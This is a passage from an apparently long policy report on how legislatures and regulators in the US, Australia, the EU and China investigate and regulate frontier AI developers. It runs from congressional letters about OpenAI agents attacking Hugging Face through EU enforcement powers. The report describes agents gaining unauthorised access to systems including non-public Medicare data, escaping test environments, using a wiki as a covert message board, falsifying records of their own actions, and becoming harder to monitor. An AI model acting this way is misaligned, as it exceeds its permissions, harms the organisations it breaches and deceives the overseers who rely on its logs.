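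Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, relied on the researchers' assessment when he wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the evaluations continue. The assessment cannot establish this because it did not determine when the company knew. OpenAI says its engineers did not see the significance of May's unauthorised traffic until July. The company's internal alerts and messages from those weeks might show who is right. A subpoena can reach those records, which an invited evaluator may never see. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not query the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity.

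Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reported that he asked 16 questions, but he did so by letter. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately urged OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a spokesman responded to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the detailed report OpenAI had already published. A company can answer a letter this way with little consequence.

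Even with complete logs, a committee might have got some facts wrong. METR found that agents had successfully falsified the record of their own actions, though on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### The Medicare breach

An unreleased OpenAI model also got into several Australian government websites in June, including one belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model reached no personal health records.

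| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches non-public Medicare statistics | 0 |
| August | OpenAI learns of the breach while reviewing training incidents | 44–74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI notifies the government by email | 84 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 98 |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer appears before a parliamentary committee | 110 |

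The government heard about the breach after 84 days, because of two delays with different causes. OpenAI's monitoring failed to detect the breach for at least 44 days. The company then knew about it for between 10 and 40 days before telling anyone, and sent the news to a publicly available email address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more facts first. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

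These admissions are better evidence than most company testimony because they made OpenAI look worse. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company had found no such incidents involving Australian government websites. The committee had no way to check that claim, though it may well be true.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the committee. A separate Australian Senate inquiry had asked him and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in writing to attend, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Parliaments in the British tradition can summon witnesses, but in practice they cannot force a person abroad to come. Mark Zuckerberg repeatedly declined to appear before a committee of the UK House of Commons in 2018. But when the head of an American software company that was suing Facebook visited London,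 the same committee compelled him to hand over internal Facebook documents he had obtained in the lawsuit, and then published them.

OpenAI still sent a senior executive across the Pacific to apologise, although nobody had compelled it to. It had good reason to repair relations with a government that was already preparing AI laws for 2027. Kwon said the company would support mandatory breach reporting and promised that it would notify affected parties immediately in future.

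### When a reporting clock would have started

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill that would require such reports by law. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* gives the longer deadline as "within 15 days of a critical safety incident", which leaves unclear whether the 15 days run from the incident or from its discovery. California's frontier AI law has the same two deadlines and counts the 15 days from discovery, so the drafters may have intended the same rule. Neither OpenAI incident appears to have put lives at imminent risk, so the 15-day deadline would be the relevant one.

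If the deadline ran from the breach itself, the Medicare report would have been due on 3 July, and OpenAI's email was 69 days late. OpenAI could not have met that deadline, because it learned of the breach only in August. With a deadline counted from discovery, the email was on time only if OpenAI found the breach on or after 26 August. The starting point matters less for the Hugging Face attack. The deadline would have been 26 July if counted from the start of the attack, or 4 August if counted from the day OpenAI traced it, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in late July.

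A reporting deadline that runs from discovery gives more time to companies with poor monitoring. It also leaves open what a company has to discover. If the unauthorised traffic in May had triggered the deadline, a report would have been due by mid-June at the latest, before either the Medicare breach or the attack on Hugging Face. But it is unclear whether a few engineers noticing odd traffic should count as discovery. A rule could set the deadline from when a company has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident occurred, and separately require the company to monitor its agents well enough to detect incidents.

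Later proposals have shorter deadlines. The FRONTIER Act in July cut the June draft's limit to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Another House bill, by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would allow seven days, explicitly counted from discovery. OpenAI would have missed that deadline for Medicare even if it had found the breach on the last day of August. Moran's bill also addresses Kwon's reason for waiting, because a company could file an incomplete report and add to it later, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

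The federal proposals would leave two gaps. First, the June draft sends reports to CAISI and to state attorneys general who ask for them, so Australia would have depended on an American office to pass on the warning. Second, the incident has to meet the legal definition. The FRONTIER Act's definition includes "loss of control", according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), but a developer could argue that an agent reading unpublished statistics was not loss of control.

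### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell officials about a problem the company has not admitted, and tell them which records to ask for. The main obstacle is fear of retaliation. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it threaten departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped those terms after the press reported them.

The June draft would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees or contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, along with double back pay, damages and legal costs. The protection is narrow because there is little federal AI law to violate. The draft would cover an engineer who revealed that the company had hidden a reportable incident, since hiding it would be illegal, but it might not cover one who warned about a danger that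 no rule addressed. A bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in 2025 would also protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. AP suggested that lawmakers were partly responding to him when they questioned OpenAI that week. AP's suggestion is fairly weak evidence that he prompted the investigation, since Hawley dated his six-page letter one day after the resignation and drew on the METR assessment. Coxon also offered a judgement rather than documents, which gives investigators much less to work with.

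### The Congress of 2027

Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings, document requests and executive testimony on safety incidents and model testing early in the year. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, they could subpoena companies that don't answer their requests. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* notes that investigations need no presidential signature, so Democrats could pursue them even if Trump vetoed their bills.

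The most detailed promises concern another company, the chipmaker Nvidia. Most of the lawmakers' statements from late November that *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects are about Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had admitted an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Republican committee leaders acted before the new Congress began. One released records of chip export licences in November, and Huang answered questions at a private and a public session in early December. AP reported that he did little to ease lawmakers' concerns. The scandal brought Huang before Congress within weeks, whereas the Hugging Face attack had produced mainly letters by mid-September.

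Democrats still have to decide who will investigate AI developers. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A new bipartisan House caucus plans to assess AI incidents as they happen, but a caucus has no subpoena power.

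Subpoenas could be difficult to enforce if a developer refuses to cooperate. A criminal contempt referral would go to Trump's Justice Department, which could decline to prosecute. The House or Senate could sue instead, but if the case took as long as Backpage's, a court order would come about ten months after the developer defied the subpoena.

### What an investigation needs in order to work

Investigators rarely lack authority. Congress can inquire into almost anything on which it might legislate, and the FTC has broad powers if it can connect its questions to consumers or competition. Investigators can get better information than a voluntary tester about what a company knew and when, but usually only after the harm has occurred. A triggering event helps them a great deal because they then know which weeks and systems to ask about, and because refusing to answer becomes embarrassing for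 the company.

If investigators cannot compel a company to produce records, the company chooses what to hand over and when, as OpenAI did with the House members. Companies must also expect these powers to be enforced, which depends on whether a court or the Justice Department will back them promptly. Even a successful subpoena only produces information. A committee or the FTC cannot use one to make a developer change its safeguards or stop a test, so their leverage comes from publicity and from the lawsuits or laws that may follow. That leverage is not very durable, because control of committees can change every two years and an agency's priorities can change with its leadership.

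People who can read the records may be the scarcest resource in an investigation. In October 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search around 50 petabytes of data for agents that had misbehaved, and its own models were doing part of the work. Even storing a copy of that data would be a serious task for a congressional committee. Its staff would have to either request narrow, well-chosen samples and test whether the logs were accurate, or rely on the company under investigation to search its own files.

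## Passing a law on frontier AI

A statute can require every frontier developer to report incidents, publish safety plans and admit auditors for as long as the law is in force, whereas a subpoena gets a committee one set of records. California and New York have enacted laws that impose some of these requirements. Congress has not, though two members of the House published a draft in June 2026. The hardest part of the negotiations since then has been deciding what should happen to the state laws.

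### Whom to cover

Most drafters start by setting a threshold for computing power. A developer can estimate before a training run how many operations it will take and therefore whether the law applies, and officials can compare the company's claim with the chips it uses. California, New York and the main federal bill all use 10^26 operations. But as GPT-5 illustrated, a model trained with less computing can be more capable. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), reduces this problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) towards the total. However, it lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so if dangerous models could be built with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

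A revenue threshold exempts universities and start-ups, but also any company that has raised billions of dollars and sold very little. The FRONTIER Act also sets a spending threshold. It defines a large developer as one that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a company must meet both thresholds, one that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would have to produce little more than incident reports and a public report on each model it released.

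Capability is closer to what lawmakers care about, but it is hard to define, and nobody can measure it reliably until the model exists, when the developer may already be using it. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of "superintelligence". According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include being able to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents arguably met the criterion on unauthorised access in July 2026, though few people would call them superintelligent.

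### What to require

The lightest common duty is to publish and follow a safety plan, usually called a frontier AI framework. Letting the company write the plan keeps the burden low and allows the plan to change with the technology, but a vague plan can satisfy the law unless a regulator sets minimum standards. The FRONTIER Act would require a regulator to set them within 180 days. Even then, a developer could change its framework if it published a justification within 30 days. This duty would have made Anthropic explain why it dropped its promise to pause development, but probably would not have made it keep the promise.

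When a company must report an incident depends heavily on the law's wording. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours from when they learn "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait until it had finished investigating, as OpenAI did in Australia. The bill also covers models that a company uses only internally, and would require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from such use, normally every three months.

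The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, is narrower. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only for systems that a company offers to others, and only if the incident happened outside structured testing. The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model. The bill therefore probably would not have applied to it.

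Audits can check whether a company followed its plan or whether the plan was good enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would pay for a yearly audit of compliance. Licensed organisations would also continually assess whether very large developers' precautions were adequate. The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It is not obvious how an auditor would compare the two. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure.

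Requiring approval before release would give a government the most control. It would also be the hardest option for officials, who would have to judge whether each model was safe enough using tests that are still immature. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers only to register and pay a fee before operating a frontier model, and registration involves no safety judgement.

The commerce secretary could instead issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on that ground in any other way. If this had been law in June 2026, the administration could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models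 on that ground, though it might have given a different one.

### Who supervises, and for how long

The June draft gave the job to CAISI. It would have established the centre in law and provided $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is about ten times the centre's current annual budget. The July bill would instead create an under secretary of commerce for AI security. An office inside an existing department can start work sooner than a new agency, and Commerce already has staff who have tested these companies' models. But the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the regulator would depend on a politician whose department also promotes American industry. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Sanders and Casar want a new agency.

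An expiry date forces a legislature to revisit the law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. It can also make a contested clause easier to accept. The June draft's audits, transparency duties and limits on state law would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them. But much of that time would go to setting up the regime. On the July bill's timetable, developers would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the deadline for the first outside assessment of adequacy could fall 18 months or more after enactment. A three-year law on that timetable might be fully in force for only half its term.

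### The three state laws

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk), protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
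| New York RAISE Act | The same computing and revenue thresholds | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | 1 January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, with no minimum revenue for the basic category | Frontier-safety duties closely related to those of the other two | Awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026 |

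The laws are similar enough that a developer could probably follow one framework in all three states. The U.S. House draft adopted many of the state laws' safety provisions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but added a revenue threshold even for the basic category of frontier developer.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, without yet introducing it as a bill. They argued that a law on AI would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft covered much more than safety, including teacher training and research funding. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors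 split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject.

In July, the House Science Committee approved the bills assigned to it. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which was introduced on 23 July and referred mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. The sponsors had spent seven weeks collecting comments and had narrowed the limits on state law, according to their statement in Capitol Releases.

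| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Audits every six months | Yearly compliance audits, plus assessments of adequacy at least every six months for the largest |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
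| Supervisor | CAISI | New under secretary of commerce |
| State laws | No state rules on how developers build models | No new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Expiry | After three years | None in the sponsors' summary |

The July bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft but could do so indefinitely (last two rows). Some critics still attacked it for the three-year freeze, which was only in the June draft.

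Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he told a broadband conference. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, an arrangement known as floor preemption. The new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues.

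At the start of December, the bill had not passed the House, and Trahan had released only a summary of the version she wanted. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then lapses, and a member has to reintroduce it.

### The fight over state laws

Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to keep states from enforcing AI laws for ten years by threatening their federal funding. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that removed his provision and left every state law in place. State lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates had also opposed the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A later attempt to preempt state AI laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes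 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In December he signed Executive Order 14365. Besides creating the litigation task force and the condition on broadband money, the order directed agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants from states whose laws conflicted with the administration's AI policy. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, both objected to the order, according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

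As of late November 2026, the task force does not appear to have won a ruling against any state law, but federal pressure may have had some effect without one. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that a frontier safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, was "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

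The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a weaker replacement in May. Colorado had already postponed its law in 2025, before the order existed, so Utah is better evidence that the White House changed an outcome.

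Other states still enacted AI laws after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the CCIA had asked for a veto. The order seems to have had the most influence where a bill was still pending or a state already had doubts about its own law.

Trahan and Obernolte offered the states federal duties in exchange for the state ones they would lose, but the exchange is uneven. The July bill bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in its three areas, yet the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, as targets. The bar also protects any company that builds an AI model, whereas the federal duties begin at 10^26 operations. A state could not require a smaller developer to report on catastrophic risk, even though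 federal law would not require it either.

### One national rule or many state laws

A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so it has to satisfy the strictest state or withdraw from it. California's legislature can therefore set a rule for people who never elected it. Schruers adds that states may define AI products differently, and that the cost of keeping up falls hardest on small businesses. His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that federal preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

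These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for frontier safety. The 131 laws cover many subjects, while the FRONTIER Act's sponsors name only three frontier statutes, which resemble one another. Those statutes' computing and revenue thresholds also exclude most small businesses. But future frontier laws may be less alike, and a company cannot easily train a separate model for each state.

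One argument for state laws is that states have already passed some. Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that companies could not comply with them. States can also correct a mistake, or respond to a new danger, without waiting for Congress. In June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it in court against other state measures. Fiefia, one of the signers, accepts a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but wants states to keep control of matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The July bill would largely let them do so.

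For frontier safety, the disagreement is mainly about whether Congress would do at least as much as the states, and keep doing it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good. A federal floor would answer much of that objection, but companies would get less from it because California could still add stricter duties. Somebody would also have to decide which law was more protective, which is easy if the two differ only in their deadlines, but much harder if one has a shorter deadline and the other covers more kinds of incident.

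Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Butler prefers a similar approach, with federal duties strong enough to match the best state laws. This approach would avoid ranking whole statutes, but companies would have to wait for courts to decide which provisions conflict.

### Legislatures that change their minds

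Legislators can also delay a law's requirements after passing it. The EU's AI Act applies in stages, and the duties for many high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into products such as machinery start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued that companies could not comply in time because the technical standards were not ready.

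The delay hardly affected frontier developers directly, because the separate duties for providers of general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The same amending law also added a ban, effective December 2026, on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the National Law Review. But the delay gave companies that had not prepared for August 2026 another 16 months, after others had already spent money to be ready. After a few delays like this, it becomes sensible for a company that doubts the next deadline to wait.

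Colorado went further and replaced its statute before the original duties applied. In both places, companies had time to lobby between the vote and the start date. A law with simpler duties can start sooner, which may be part of why SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect three months later without a postponement.

### When laws pass

Public attention after an incident helps a bill, but less than one might expect. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its testing environment. The draft was already seven weeks old, so the incident did not prompt the bill. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the speaker to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, and in November, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or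 major factor in their choice. There was still no federal frontier AI law by December. California passed SB 53 in 2025 without a comparable incident.

A sponsor on the right committee can get a bill a hearing, and Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee. But the FRONTIER Act had made no recorded progress there by 9 September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By then the Science Committee had already dealt with its less contentious share of the package. The sponsors' seats did not resolve the dispute over state law. From January, Trahan will be in the majority, which controls the committee's agenda, and Obernolte will be in the minority.

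The best evidence that industry support matters comes from California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm. Several large developers had opposed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, which relied on transparency and had Anthropic's endorsement. Wiener had also dropped the most demanding duties, so it is hard to say whether Newsom cared more about the bill's content or about who supported it.

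Representative Sam Liccardo says that disclosure, transparency and outside audits already have support from both large developers and safety advocates. But part of the industry's support for a federal law depends on getting a single national standard, and Trahan's rewrite removes much of that uniformity. Developers might still accept the duties if they expected stricter state laws without a federal law, but a federal floor would let states pass those stricter laws anyway.

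Congress often attaches smaller measures to a bill it has to pass, such as the budget or the annual defence bill, because opponents are reluctant to defeat the whole bill. Attempts to attach preemption to both failed in 2025. In the Senate, opponents could remove the provision without changing the rest of the budget bill. The defence bill that became law did include rules that faced far less opposition, on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A must-pass bill therefore seems to help a provision that most members accept but would not otherwise find time for. In November 2026 members were trying to use the next one to pass limits on chip exports. Lieu also wants his kill-switch bill passed before the session ends.

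### Divided government from January 2027

The last requirement, a president who will sign the bill, looks the hardest to meet in 2027. Trump wants a national standard because it would override state laws, while Democrats now favour a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. If he vetoed the Democrats' version, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The bill would normally need 60 Senate votes just to reach the president, four more than Democrats have.

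Republicans have broken with Trump over AI before, in the 99–1 vote, but that vote was to leave their states alone, which is easier for them than imposing new duties on companies against the president's wishes. At the panel in December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal movement but doubted it would be very comprehensive.

A narrow law has a better chance of passing. Incident reporting appears in proposals from both parties and would put little burden on a careful company. Congress could attach it to the defence bill in late 2027 without settling what happens to state laws. The president probably wouldn't accept even this without another serious incident or pressure from the companies.

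States face fewer obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah, this time as a state senator. He won his primary in June with 69.5% of the vote, four months after the White House letter. Many things affect local primaries, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his chances with Republican voters.

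## Enforcing the rules: regulators, auditors and fines

An enforcer of a frontier AI law first has to detect a possible breach and prove it, then order the company to correct it. If that fails, the enforcer can fine the company or, under some laws, take its product off the market. The EU has the most complete set of these powers over frontier models. Its AI Office gained them on 2 August 2026, and by early December it had used only the power to ask questions.

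### What the EU requires of model providers

Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some models also carry "systemic risk", or a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, offensive cyber operations and chemical and biological incidents among these risks. According to the Commission's published answers on the law, providers of such models must notify the Commission, evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California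 and New York.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027. The duties are general, so a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. For example, a company that signs the safety chapter agrees to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they comply.

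According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The AI Office can check a signatory's conduct against specific commitments, but it may first have to argue with Meta about what the law requires.

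### From a question to a market ban

Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the Commission's powers over model providers, which the AI Office exercises on its behalf:

| Article of the AI Act | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply or reduce risks, restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it |
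| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model, without proving that the model was unsafe.

The power to demand access gives evaluators much more than a voluntary tester can expect. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), they can ask for the model's weights, its source code and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off logging of their work, which should make it harder for a company to learn the test questions and train its model to pass.

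Before ordering a correction, the Commission normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. To impose a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the conduct to issue the fine. Each formal step restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total plus any time spent in court.

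The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach. It has never used this power on an AI model. Such an order could cut off access to a model that runs on the company's servers, but it could not delete copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

### What the AI Office has done so far

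| Date (2026) | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The enforcement powers begin |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests for information |
| 7 September | The Commission confirms that OpenAI filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board |
| 9 October | The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, names OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies as recipients of requests |
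| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission receives both companies' replies |

Accounts differ on some of the dates. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the first requests on 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the earlier date, and he is more likely to have seen the letters because he is a lawyer who represents model providers.

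One set of August requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Model providers must answer these requests, even though they were titled "Simple request for information". The official text in the European Commission's *Article 91* says that providers "shall supply the information requested".

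OpenAI and Anthropic had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

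Detection is the weakest part of the system so far. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that Brussels still had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

The AI Office can also learn of breaches through an anonymous inbox for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on someone else's model, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of model providers.

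Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the law covers a failed test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin say this puts the summer's incidents outside the AI Office's authority, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources say the Commission will probably answer that the incidents could show a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports that argument because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as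 well as its sale and use.

The facts of the Hugging Face attack only partly support each side. OpenAI used two models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The White House had cleared Sol for broad release a few days earlier, so the exemption fits that model poorly. But an unreleased internal model carried out most of the attack. The wiki in Graz gives the Commission a clearer connection to Europe than Hugging Face does, since that company is based mainly in the United States.

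OpenAI could also object that its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before the power to fine took effect. The duties already applied then, but the Commission would have a stronger case for fining anything that continued into August, such as poor monitoring or a late report.

Even if the Commission wins these arguments, enforcement may be slow. It opened proceedings against Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, under the EU's Digital Services Act in October 2024 and fined it €200 million about 19 months later, in May 2026. In October 2026 it accepted Temu's plan to correct some of the violations, with a four-month deadline and an independent audit, according to Fakti.bg's *EC*. At the same pace, proceedings against OpenAI that began in January 2027 would lead to a fine in about August 2028.

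### China: approval before launch

China does much of its enforcement before a service is released. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must first carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the provincial office reviews the material and tests the service, then passes the case to the national regulator. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

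A 2024 technical document described how companies had to run the assessment. They had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and could refuse no more than 5% of a set it was supposed to answer.

A regulator that controls market entry has much less to prove. It can leave an application pending, and the company loses sales every day it waits, whereas the AI Office has to build a case against a product that is already earning money. But the Chinese tests focus heavily on political and other forbidden content, so a service could pass them and still be dangerous in other ways. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they would not have applied to a model's escape during an internal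 test.

### State attorneys general

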